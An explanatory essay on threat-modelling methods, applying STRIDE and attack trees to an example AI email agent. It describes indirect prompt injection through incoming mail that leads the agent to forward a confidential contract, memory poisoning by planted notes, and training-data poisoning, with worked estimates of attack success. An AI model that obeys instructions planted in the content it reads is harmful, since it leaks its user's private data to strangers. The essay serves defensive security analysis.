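# Comparing STRIDE, attack trees and AI-specific threat modelling, and judging a method without trials

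## What a threat-modelling method consists of, and an example AI agent

Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong with a system, done before an attack or accident reveals it. Engineers usually do it on a design, while changes are still easy to make, and produce a list of threats with a decision about each. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was good enough.

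Two methods from the late 1990s, STRIDE and attack trees, are still the main reference points for threat modelling. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft, is named after six kinds of attack, and the analyst looks for each kind across a diagram of the system. An attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made popular, starts from an attacker's goal and splits it into the ways of achieving it. Newer methods extend one or the other to machine learning, or start afresh. *Threat analysis of software systems* (2018), by Tuma, Calikli and Scandariato, compared 26 methods before anyone had connected language models to mailboxes. An overview from the University of Wisconsin warns that evaluating methods can distract a team from improving its software. That is a reasonable concern, but the evaluation goes faster once the team knows which parts of a method can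 differ.

### Basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files or payments. The example here is an agent that reads and answers email for one person. An *asset* is anything of value to somebody, such as the contents of the mailbox or the user's reputation with the people the agent writes to. A *threat* is a possible event that would harm an asset, such as a stranger getting the agent to forward a confidential contract. A *vulnerability* is the weakness that makes the threat possible. In this example, the weakness is that the agent follows instructions it finds in incoming mail. An *attacker* is a person or group trying to carry out the threat.

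These are roughly the senses in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, though its *threat* entry alone gives about twenty wordings, one of which defines a threat as a likelihood. NIST's *threat source* entry includes situations that trigger a vulnerability by accident, so a threat needs no attacker. SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023), from an industry group for software security, defines a threat as an action that someone could take against a system. If the agent misreads a name and sends the contract to the wrong Maria, that is a threat under NIST's definition but arguably not under SAFECode's. Two analysts who found the same problems could therefore report different numbers of threats.

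A *trust boundary* is a line where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A stranger's email crosses one when it arrives in the user's mailbox. Analysts examine these boundaries most closely because they are where one part of the system accepts input from a less trusted part.

The phrase "threat model" has two meanings, which Microsoft's *Security Briefs* column distinguishes. "What's your threat model?" is a question about requirements, namely which attackers the system must withstand. "Have you threat modeled that component?" is about analysing a design. AI security papers often use the phrase in the first sense. For example, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks under three threat models, each an assumption about the attacker's access. An external attacker can only plant material where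 the agent will find it, a user-level attacker can write to the agent directly, and an internal attacker controls some of the agent's components. A threat-modelling method is for threat modelling in the second sense, analysing a design.

A threat-modelling method produces a document. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a paper on applications built around language models, repeats a standard account of the contents: an abstraction of the system, profiles of potential attackers with their goals and methods, and a list of the threats that may arise. SAFECode's *Tactical Threat Modeling* (2017) adds that each finding should become a requirement that states the problem and the control that addresses it, preferably with guidance on building the control. For the forwarded contract, the problem is that the agent obeys text in messages, and a control might be that the user approves every attachment to a new address.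 Some users will click "approve" without looking, and the document should record that remaining risk too. A checklist in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) also calls for the method's name, its limits, and validation against something other than the authors' own judgement, with the validation being much the hardest to supply.

### The parts of a method

A threat-modelling method is a procedure for finding threats. It needs a way to describe the system, prompts for the analyst, background knowledge and a stopping rule. Many methods also rank the threats.

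The usual **description** is a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the processes, the data stores and the flows between them, with trust boundaries drawn across the flows. Other notations also work, and SAFECode's 2017 guide allows flexibility in format as long as the description is accurate. The choice still matters because an analyst working from a diagram tends to miss whatever it leaves out.

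**Prompts** are the questions that lead the analyst from the description to particular threats. (They are unrelated to the prompts people type into a language model.) *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that STRIDE's prompts map types of diagram element to categories of threat. For a data store, for example, the analyst considers information disclosure. In an attack tree, the prompt is closer to "how else could the attacker get this?"

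A prompt is of little help to someone who doesn't know how attacks work, so threat modelling also needs **knowledge**. In *Systematic Literature Review of Threat Modeling Concepts* (2023), Lohmann, Albuquerque and Machado report the view that threat modelling requires a sound grasp of the system's technical domain as well as security expertise, and that a library of common threats helps.

**Ranking** can change what the analyst finds. About half of the 26 methods use risk to prioritise their results, according to Tuma (2018) in *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compares ranking at the end with a "risk-first" approach, in which analysts go straight to the high risks. This saves time, but they never examine the lower risks, and Tuma concedes that her own risk-first method is unsuitable for anyone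 who wants full coverage.

The scale used for ranking threats is also disputed. The traditional score multiplies impact by likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* rejects this for very large deployments because, at a billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens a thousand times a day. It proposes setting priority by impact and using likelihood to shape the response. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for a new method, argues that the problem starts before scoring. Unless the analyst first states what the system must preserve, severity ratings have no fixed basis and drift towards whatever looks most technical or most recent. For the email agent, one such statement might be "no attachment goes to an address the user has not approved".

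The **stopping rule** is the part methods most often leave vague. SAFECode's rule of thumb is that the model is complete once the team has listed every exposed attack surface whose compromise would matter, and possibly the likely controls as well. SANS's *Ask the Expert John Steven* says a team is probably never done, and leaves the decision about when to stop to the organisation's risk policy. STRIDE ends when the analyst has considered every relevant category for every element, but reaching that point shows only that she has finished the procedure. Tuma and colleagues found that the methods in their review rarely defined the procedure precisely or assured the quality of its results.

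### What is not a method

A *threat catalogue* is a list of known threats or attack techniques. On its own, it doesn't specify where in a system to look or when to stop. SAFECode's 2017 guide groups STRIDE with such catalogues, as an aid to enumeration alongside the various "top ten" lists. That seems right for STRIDE's six threat categories alone, but they become a method when combined with the diagram, the mapping and the instruction to visit every element. Other catalogues can also become methods if someone adds a rule for applying them. SAFECode gives the example of a library with triggers, where a product that has a web interface and does not check its inputs and outputs prompts the analyst to consider cross-site scripting (an attack that gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser). AI catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications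 can become methods in the same way.

A tool is also different from a method. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a common type of tool, such as OWASP Threat Dragon, in which the user draws a data flow diagram and the software suggests stock STRIDE threats based on element types and boundary crossings. Tuma says that Microsoft's own tool generates categories of threat rather than actual threats. If the output is "Tampering, mailbox", somebody still has to work out what the tampering would be. ThreatForest goes further by using language-model agents to generate the attack trees. A test of such a system measures the method and the model together.

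The results of threat modelling also depend on the analyst's skill. The Threat Modeling Manifesto rejects the idea of a "hero threat modeler" and holds that everyone can and should do this work. SAFECode's 2017 guide says that there is no substitute for experience, and that STRIDE may require more of it than a team without a security expert has. It also mentions cryptographers who spent considerable time on the details of a system's cryptography when the system may not have needed cryptography at all. The two positions are compatible, because people can gain experience. But differences in skill make methods hard to compare, since a team using method A may find more threats than a team using method B only because its members are more skilled.

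### The AI terms

In machine learning, a *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to examples, called *training data*, rather than from hand-written rules. A language model takes in text and produces text. Its *context* is everything it receives for one response, which includes the operator's instructions, the user's request and anything else the surrounding software adds. *Retrieval* fetches documents and adds them to the context. *Memory* holds notes from earlier work, which the software can put back into the context. *Tools* are functions that the model can call and the software runs. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which only read, from execution tools, which change something in the world, for instance by sending an email.

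Three attacks are common. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In *evasion*, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and crafts an input that it gets wrong, such as spam reworded to get past a filter. In *model extraction*, the attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers.

*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, though it did not come from the operator. An attacker can type the text in directly or leave it in a web page, document or email that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft attributes the problem to AI systems taking in conversation and instructions as a single stream, whereas conventional programs treat untrusted input as data.

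### The email agent

The agent has two outside parties, the *user* and an *outside correspondent*, who may be anyone with an email address. It has three processes. The *orchestrator* is ordinary software that assembles the context and passes messages, the *language model* decides what to do, and the *tool executor* carries out approved actions. The two data stores are the *mailbox* and the *long-term memory*. Eleven data flows connect these elements.

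| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Orchestrator | Requests |
| 2 | Orchestrator | User | Answers and reports |
| 3 | Correspondent | Mailbox | Incoming email |
| 4 | Mailbox | Orchestrator | Messages to read |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Language model | The assembled context |
| 6 | Language model | Orchestrator | Replies and proposed actions |
| 7 | Orchestrator | Memory | Notes to keep |
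| 8 | Memory | Orchestrator | Notes from earlier work |
| 9 | Orchestrator | Tool executor | Actions to carry out |
| 10 | Tool executor | Orchestrator | Results |
| 11 | Tool executor | Correspondent | Outgoing email |

For example, suppose the user asks the agent to confirm a delivery date with a supplier (flow 1). The orchestrator fetches the supplier's last message (4) and any notes about the supplier (8), and sends them to the model with the request (5). The model proposes a reply (6). The orchestrator passes it to the tool executor (9), which sends it (11) and reports back (10). The orchestrator then stores a note that the supplier now delivers on Tuesdays (7) and tells the user that the job is done (2).

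The email agent is smaller than the system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues analysed at a real company. That system reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports, and it has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. The email agent is still exposed to attack. Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven design dimensions and argue that more flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. The email agent is at the flexible end on four of them: it takes input from anybody, the model chooses the steps, it can act as well as read, and its memory persists between sessions. Its fixed set of tools and plain text interface are less flexible. Its access to sensitive data is harder to grade, because the mailbox is one known source that could contain anything.

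The simplest version of the drawing has one trust boundary, around the processes and stores. Flows 1, 2, 3 and 11 cross it. Flow 4 does not, although it may carry text written by a stranger, which flow 5 then passes to the model alongside the user's request. Microsoft advises treating the assembly of the context as a separate security boundary, and an analyst who followed that advice would draw a second line at the orchestrator. Memory raises a similar problem. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning, the planting of false notes or instructions, as the work of an internal attacker with direct access. In this design, an outsider might do it by email, if the model reads a false claim in a message and proposes saving it as a note.

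The diagram doesn't include training data, because the model is already trained. Someone who works only from the eleven flows therefore has no element to examine for data poisoning.

### Eliciting a threat and expressing it

A claim that a method "covers" prompt injection can mean two things. A method *elicits* a threat when one of its steps directs the analyst to it. A method can *express* a threat when the threat fits the method's categories once someone has thought of it.

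An analyst who is new to AI might apply STRIDE's tampering prompt to flow 4 (could anyone alter this data on the way?), see that the connection is encrypted, write "no" and move on. Her answer is correct, but the attacker wrote the message and has no need to alter it. It arrives exactly as sent, including the line that tells the agent to forward the contract. If a colleague explained prompt injection to her the next day, she could easily classify it as tampering, since the stranger has changed the model's instructions, or as elevation of privilege, since the stranger is now using the user's right to send mail. So STRIDE can express the threat, but it did not elicit it here. Another method might include a step to list, for every flow into the model, everyone who can write text that ends up in it. For flow 5 the list would include any stranger with an email address, which would make the attack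 easy to spot.

How well a method elicits threats depends on who is using it. O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, a chapter of Adam Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling*, describes STRIDE as "more like an elicitation technique", but expects the team to understand the framework and know how to use it. An analyst who had just read about prompt injection might well have thought of it when prompted to consider tampering. Anyone can check at a desk whether a method expresses a threat, by taking a known attack and looking for a category that fits. Testing whether the method elicits the threat is harder, because it requires an analyst who does not already know about the attack.

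## Applying STRIDE to an AI agent

STRIDE first appeared on 1 April 1999 in Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products*, a paper in an internal Microsoft journal. Kohnfelder and Garg asked every product team to check its designs against six kinds of threat before looking for vulnerabilities in the code. Outsiders could not read the paper for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

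Microsoft's early threat modelling relied heavily on brainstorming, which suited experts better than ordinary developers. According to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), the more structured version came from Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's analysis of known vulnerabilities, including cases from Microsoft's security response centre. The team built a table of the threats that tend to occur at each type of diagram element. The table reflects the problems for which Microsoft was issuing updates, well over a decade before AI agents, and Shostack expects other organisations to extend or replace it.

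### The six categories

Each STRIDE category covers threats that violate a property a secure system should have. The properties and definitions below come from Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), and the examples come from the email agent.

| Category | Property violated | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A stranger writes as the user's manager |
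| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone edits a note in the memory |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | The user denies sending an email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | A reply to one supplier quotes another's prices |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | A flood of long messages stalls the agent |
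| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | A stranger gets the agent to send mail as the user |

STRIDE's categories overlap. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* gives the example of an attacker who elevates his privilege and then tampers with data. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues classify a threat that could be either denial of service or tampering as tampering, and advise readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology". That is good advice for finding threats, but the overlap makes it harder to count how many threats of each kind a method found.

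### The four steps

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Draw the data flow diagram and write down the security assumptions, for example that connections to the mail server are encrypted.
2. Look up which categories apply to each element. Outside parties get spoofing and repudiation. Flows and stores get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes get all six.
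3. Look for concrete threats in each category, using threat trees.
4. Document the threats, in any format.

A *threat tree* here is a ready-made checklist arranged as a hierarchy. Howard and Lipner's book *The Security Development Lifecycle* (2006) contains twelve. Hernan and colleagues show what the trees add, using a system in which sales staff send their figures to a server. When they first walked through the diagram, they overlooked that a salesperson could submit the same genuine figures twice, perhaps to win a trip to Hawaii. They found the gap through a question about defences against replayed messages, in the tree for tampering with a data flow. For the email agent, the same question might reveal that a genuine invoice could arrive twice and the agent could forward it twice for payment. A team that works only from STRIDE's six category names is therefore using a weaker method. Because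 the trees date from 2006, a team analysing an agent also has to add its own branches for prompt injection.

Assumptions can save time, but they can also cause an analyst to miss threats. If she accepts "the model follows only the operator and the user" as a description of the design, she has ruled out prompt injection before she starts.

How the diagram is drawn matters just as much. Hernan and colleagues want a process between every person and every data store. Flow 3 of the email agent breaks this rule, because the correspondent writes to the mailbox with no mail server in between. They also let the analyst merge similar elements that use the same technology and sit inside one trust boundary. Merging the orchestrator, the model and the tool executor into a single "agent" would save a lot of work, but it would remove flow 5, where a stranger's text reaches the model, from the diagram. *Model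 Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of a standard for connecting models to tools, keeps the language model as a separate component, which seems the right choice here too.

### Per element and per interaction

The steps above are for STRIDE *per element*, in which the analyst examines each element separately. In STRIDE *per interaction*, she examines each combination of source, flow and destination. The email agent has 18 elements but only 11 interactions, one for each flow. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) notes that the per-interaction version has a larger mapping table and is reputed to be hard to use without a reference chart. In their own trial, Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference between the variants in precision or productivity.

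In *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, Sion, Wuyts and colleagues describe the problems with analysing a system one element at a time. They studied LINDDUN, a privacy method modelled on STRIDE, but their reasoning also applies to STRIDE. An analyst can miss a threat that arises through only one of an element's connections. She can also waste time on threats that the direction of the data makes impossible, or record the same threat three times, at the source, the flow and the destination.

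If STRIDE is applied per interaction, the analyst would examine the orchestrator, the context and the model together, and would ask what might go wrong when the model processes what it receives. That question is closer to prompt injection than asking whether somebody altered the context on the way. But a stranger's text passes through three data flows (3, 4 and 5) to reach the model, and an interaction covers only one. Hernan and colleagues concede more generally that they cannot show that components which individually resist a threat will still resist it once joined, and they say that threats often appear only when systems are connected.

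Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* generates threats from rules about a data flow's source, its target and the boundaries it crosses. SAFECode describes a similar library with triggers. A team could write such a rule for any language model that receives text from outsiders, but only if someone on the team already knew why the rule was needed.

### The 61 cells

A *cell* is one element paired with one category. The per-element pass on the email agent has 61 of them.

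| Element type | Elements | Categories each | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Data flows | 11 | 3 | 33 |
| Data stores | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Processes | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 18 | | 61 |

The total depends on how the diagram is drawn. Including the missing mail server would add one process and one flow, raising the total to 70 cells, while merging the three processes would reduce it to 37. A cell may also contain several threats or none, so the total measures the work involved but is a poor measure of the danger.

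**Correspondent, spoofing.** Anyone can send an email that appears to come from the user's manager. Kohnfelder and Garg listed forged email as an example in 1999. Forged email is more dangerous with an agent because the agent may act on the message before a person has seen it, but an analyst can find the threat without knowing about AI.

**User, repudiation.** Shostack's first example in the 2007 chart is "I didn't send that email", which may be true when the user has an agent. The analyst would look for a record of who decided what, and find that the diagram has no log. If the team adds one, the log also gets a repudiation cell under Shostack's 2008 version of the method, because an attacker might delete the entries.

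**Flow 4**, from the mailbox to the orchestrator, has three cells to consider. Information disclosure covers eavesdropping, which encryption largely prevents. Denial of service covers a stranger sending thousands of long messages, so that the agent falls behind or runs up a large bill. Prompt injection might turn up under tampering, but an analyst who checks only for changes in transit will miss it, like the newcomer in the earlier example.

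She may not examine flow 4 at all, because it lies entirely inside the trust boundary in the simplest diagram. Hernan and colleagues recommend spending less effort on such flows but not ignoring them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which analyses a healthcare assistant, assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. On the email agent's simplest diagram, that assumption would remove both flow 4 and flow 5 from the analysis. The healthcare study is less likely to miss such flows because it draws eight boundaries, including separate ones for the orchestrator and for interaction with the language model.

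An analyst who checks the agent's memory for tampering by looking at access rights will be satisfied, because only the orchestrator can write to it. The 2007 definition of tampering, "modifying data or code", gives her little reason to look further. Kohnfelder and Garg's original 1999 description is better here because it includes "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly". The orchestrator is a trusted entity, and it stores whatever notes the model proposes after reading a stranger's email. An analyst using the 1999 wording has a reasonable chance of finding memory poisoning.

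**Language model, all six cells.** Spoofing could be a fake service posing as the model, and tampering could mean someone altering its parameters. For repudiation, the analyst asks whether anyone could later tell whether the user or the model made a decision. Information disclosure covers a reply that reveals another person's mail or the operator's instructions, and denial of service covers a message that sets off an endless series of tool calls.

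Elevation of privilege is the STRIDE category closest to prompt injection. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples include "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process". They had in mind buffer overruns, bugs in which oversized input overwrites a program's memory, but the phrase also describes the email attack well if "native code" is changed to "instructions". An experienced analyst might make that connection, but a beginner would more likely check the model's permissions, see that it can only propose actions, and move on.

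**Flow 11, information disclosure.** The connection is encrypted, so eavesdroppers can't read the contract. But the agent chooses the address, so it could still send the contract to the wrong Maria. That accident is also information disclosure, but an analyst would not find it by asking who could intercept the message.

### What STRIDE elicits, expresses and misses

The table shows the likely result for a competent analyst who is new to AI and uses the standard prompts. "Missed" means the threat has no place on this diagram or in the six categories.

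| Threat | Result | Cell or cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forged email from a manager | Elicited | Correspondent, spoofing |
| Dispute over who sent a message | Elicited | User, repudiation |
| Flood of messages | Elicited | Flow 4, denial of service |
| Prompt injection by email | Expressed only | Data and instructions share a channel |
| False note planted in memory | Expressed, possibly elicited | Depends on the wording of "tampering" |
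| Contract sent to the wrong Maria | Expressed only | No attacker |
| Poisoned training data | Missed | No training data on the diagram |
| Safeguard that fails once in a thousand runs | Missed | Behaviour varies between runs |
| User relies on a wrong answer | Missed | No attacker |

The training-data gap is the easiest to fix. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a supplement to Microsoft's guidance, includes training data stores in the analysis and tells teams to assume the data is compromised. The training data has to be modelled as a store so that the analysis covers tampering. Adding the model's provider as an outside party isn't enough, because the analysis of outside parties covers only spoofing and repudiation.

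How much that helps depends on whether the team trains a model, operates one that someone else trained, or calls one over the internet, a distinction made in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI*. A team that only calls a model can't inspect or clean the training data, but Shostack (2026) points out in *PHANTOM-B* that it can still consider the risk of poisoned data when choosing a model. He cites a finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to compromise models across a wide range of sizes.

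*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, which leaves them open to prompt injection. It also reports that training them to favour trusted instructions reduces the risk without removing it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) adapts STRIDE to this problem by placing one boundary where untrusted text enters the prompt and another after the model has produced its output. It classes the threats at both as tampering but keeps them separate, because a control at one boundary does not protect the other. On the email agent, these boundaries would cross flows 5 and 6.

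Variation between runs is harder to fit into STRIDE, because an analyst normally fills a cell by deciding whether a threat applies. Microsoft says that the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs, so teams need to consider a range of behaviour, including rare but severe failures. For this reason, *STRIDE-AI* (2026) ran each of its 50 attack prompts against a chatbot three times. If the email agent usually asks before sending an attachment but occasionally doesn't, a STRIDE analyst could record the consequence as information disclosure, but the procedure wouldn't lead her to ask how often it happens.

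Harm without an attacker is a more awkward case. Kohnfelder and Garg included accidents from the beginning, defining a threat as any potentially harmful occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", but most of STRIDE's prompts describe an attack. In a closing section of their 1999 paper, they discuss administrators who open untrusted documents while holding full privileges, often with no bad intent, and say that software alone can't completely address the problem. The email agent routinely works this way, reading strangers' messages while holding the user's right to send mail. Microsoft's current guidance also covers users who rely on wrong answers or use a system for something it wasn't designed to do.

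Several published STRIDE analyses of AI systems can't show which threats the method elicits, because the threats came from other sources. The Model Context Protocol study used STRIDE to sort threats from earlier lists. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* and *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) both build on a full per-element pass over the same healthcare assistant, but take their AI threats from MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) adapts the meanings of the six categories to language models. These studies are decent evidence that STRIDE can express AI threats. By contrast, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods, and none identified leakage of the operator's instructions as a threat, although this is an ordinary case of information disclosure.

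### The dispute over whether STRIDE fits AI

In a February post about its development process, Microsoft (2026) says that traditional threat models fail to account for prompt injection, data poisoning and malicious tool interactions. It argues that conventional software has clear trust boundaries, while AI systems mix data, tools and agents on one platform. The post does not include a STRIDE analysis showing where the method fails.

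*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, makes the more specific objection that STRIDE's table requires each element to have one type, while an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. This objection has some force if the analyst draws the whole agent as a single circle, but much less if they draw the model, the memory and the tool executor separately. STRIDE already applies all six threat categories to processes, so reclassifying the model from a process to an actor would not add any. Bishop Fox also accepts that STRIDE is sufficient for a simple agent that only passes requests to an internal database, which faces much the same threats as an ordinary program would.

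The best-known defender of STRIDE is Adam Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat-modelling process when he wrote the 2008 account and now sells training in the subject. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he replied to Microsoft's 2019 supplement that some of its new questions amounted to requests for a better diagram. For example, analysts could address "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" by including the training data in the diagram. But he wrote that he would not expect STRIDE to uncover perturbation attacks, which make small changes to an input so that a model processes it incorrectly, unless the analysts had special training.

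In his 2026 paper, Shostack keeps STRIDE for the whole system and says that data flow diagrams need no extension to show language models. He adds eight prompts for the language-model parts because STRIDE may not bring out the threats specific to them. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, he concedes that generative AI has behaviours "traditional threat models weren't designed to catch". His colleague Dandy complains in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that AI catalogues keep leading engineers to threats they already had from STRIDE, but agrees that a team can't treat a language model like a traditional database.

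Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* presents its approach as an extension of traditional practice. It tells teams to map prompt construction, memory access, tool calls, incoming data and human approval points, all of which fit on a data flow diagram. It still links to the 2019 supplement, in which Marshall and colleagues describe many machine-learning attacks in STRIDE's terms. They compare some perturbation attacks to remote elevation of privilege, and the recovery of private training data to information disclosure. But their entry for model theft ends in a question mark, and they call repurposing a model for another task simply "an abuse scenario".

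Microsoft's earlier approach to threat modelling allowed for some risk to remain. Hernan and colleagues told teams to repeat the process until they were comfortable with the remaining threats, and Shostack's 2008 account lists accepting a risk as one of four possible responses. Microsoft's 2026 guidance therefore unfairly describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that teams can mitigate risks completely.

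STRIDE's defenders and critics both want a fuller diagram and new questions, and they differ mainly over whether the result is still STRIDE. For the email agent, a better diagram includes the training data and puts a boundary across flow 5, but a beginner could still miss prompt injection. To find it, she also needs to ask who wrote the text that reaches the model and what the model could do if it followed instructions in that text. The defenders are right that the diagram and the element-by-element search remain useful, but the critics are right that STRIDE's original questions are not enough. A team that says it has "done STRIDE" on an agent should be able to show which questions it asked at flow 5.

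## Building and calculating attack trees for an AI agent

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal, whereas STRIDE starts from a diagram of the system. Schneier (1999) put this goal at the top of the tree in *Attack Trees*, as the *root*, and the ways of reaching it underneath. Each way is a smaller goal with its own branches. The analyst stops when she reaches single actions, the *leaves*.

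An attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node, but all of the branches under an AND node. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, the root is an OR node because a thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief has to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

To build a tree, the analyst lists the attacker's possible goals, starts a separate tree for each one, and adds every attack she can think of. She repeats this down the branches and then gives the tree to someone else, who adds what she missed. Schneier says this may take several months. Shostack (2014) notes that a team can use trees to find threats or to organise threats it found by another method. If a team built a tree only to organise threats, that tree is not evidence that the method helps find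 them.

### A tree for the email agent

Suppose the organisation's main worry is that private mail will leave it. The tree below has two branches, and all its figures are invented.

| Node | Type | Probability | Cost to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail leaves the organisation | OR | 0.053 | $220 |
| 1. The agent sends it on a stranger's instruction | AND | 0.036 | $510 |
| 1.1 The instruction reaches the model | Leaf | 0.9 | $10 |
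| 1.2 The model follows it | Leaf | 0.05 | $500 |
| 1.3 The email goes out without approval | Leaf | 0.8 | $0 |
| 2. The attacker uses a stolen login | AND | 0.018 | $220 |
| 2.1 The attacker gets the user's login | Leaf | 0.02 | $200 |
| 2.2 The login is enough to export the mail | Leaf | 0.9 | $20 |

The analyst estimates values only for the leaves and calculates the other nodes from them. Under Schneier's rule for cost, an AND node costs the sum of its children, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. The stolen login costs $220 and the injected instruction costs $510 (mostly for testing different wordings), so the cheapest attack costs $220.

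For probability, she multiplies the children of an AND node:

- Branch one: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036
- Branch two: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

Each leaf's probability must be the chance that its step succeeds once the earlier steps in its branch have succeeded. The 0.05, for example, is the chance that the model follows an instruction it has already read. This is easy to get wrong at leaf 1.3, because a message plausible enough to persuade the model may also persuade the user to approve the email.

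*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) explains two ways to calculate the probability at an OR node. The probability of the likeliest attack is the larger of the two branch values, 3.6%. The probability that at least one attack succeeds is higher, and if the branches are independent, it is 1 − (1 − 0.036) × (1 − 0.018), or about 5.3%. Anyone who reports a probability for the root should state which of the two it is.

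The analyst can also use the tree to test a defence before anyone builds it. If a stricter approval step cut leaf 1.3 from 0.8 to 0.1, branch one would fall to 0.45% and the total to about 2.2%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the stolen login, which has little to do with AI. Schneier reached a similar conclusion about the email encryption program PGP, whose users worried about key length even though an attacker could more easily record what they typed.

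### What a tree means formally

Schneier explained his trees by example and gave no formal semantics, as Mantel and Probst (2019) point out, so it was not always clear exactly which attacks a tree described. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied a definition. An *attack* is a collection of leaf actions, an *attack suite* is a set of attacks, and the meaning of a tree is its attack suite. The analyst can work out the suite from the bottom:

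- A leaf gives one attack, which consists of that action alone.
- An OR node gives all the attacks of all its children.
- An AND node gives every combination of one attack from each child, joined together.

The email tree therefore describes two attacks, {1.1, 1.2, 1.3} and {2.1, 2.2}. These sets leave out the intermediate nodes, so two analysts who group the same attacks differently have drawn equivalent trees. Anyone comparing the output of two methods should compare the attack suites, because one analyst may have drawn more nodes for the same attacks.

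Mauw and Oostdijk also worked out when it is safe to pass values up a tree. The rule for AND must distribute over the rule for OR, as multiplication does over addition. The rules for finding the cheapest attack, which add costs at AND nodes and take the minimum at OR nodes, meet this condition because x + min(y, z) always equals min(x + y, x + z).

The calculated cost of defending against every attack can depend on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose an attacker must inject an instruction, which costs 5 to prevent, and then get the mail out by attachment (3 to prevent) or by link (4). To stop one attack, the defender blocks its cheapest step, and to stop several, she adds up the costs. If the tree includes the injection step once, the result is min(5, 3 + 4) = 5. If it lists the same two attacks separately, the result is min(5, 3) + min(5, 4) = 7.

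Shared leaves cause a different error. Suppose the attacker needs a way in and a way out. The way in could be a supplier's account for $300 or an employee's login for $200, and the way out could be the same login or a $400 tool. Adding the cheapest option at each step gives $400, but the real cost is $200 because the attacker buys the login only once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with this structure and prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share leaves, so no known method is fast in every case. The analyst can just list the attacks for a tree as small as the email agent's.

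Mauw and Oostdijk's definition also ignores the order of the steps. This doesn't affect the sums above, but it matters for memory poisoning, where the agent must store the false note before it can act on it. Later versions add a *sequential AND* node, whose children must succeed from left to right.

Mantel and Probst also point out that the formal definitions do not satisfactorily connect the leaf actions to the goal at the root. In the email tree, the calculation would be the same even if the email sent contained nothing private. Only the analyst can check that the leaf actions in each branch together achieve the goal.

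### One hundred messages

The 3.6% for branch one is the chance that a single message succeeds. But email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker might send 100 messages. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.036)^100, or about 97%. If all the messages succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 3.6%.

This assumption matters far more than any plausible error in a leaf. Doubling the chance that the model follows the instruction only doubles the result, to 7.2%, whereas the choice between these two assumptions changes it 27-fold. The truth probably lies somewhere between them:

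| Assumption about the 100 messages | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every step is a fresh chance each time | 97% |
| The approval step stops all of them or none | 79% |
| The approval step and the mail filter each stop all or none | 72% |
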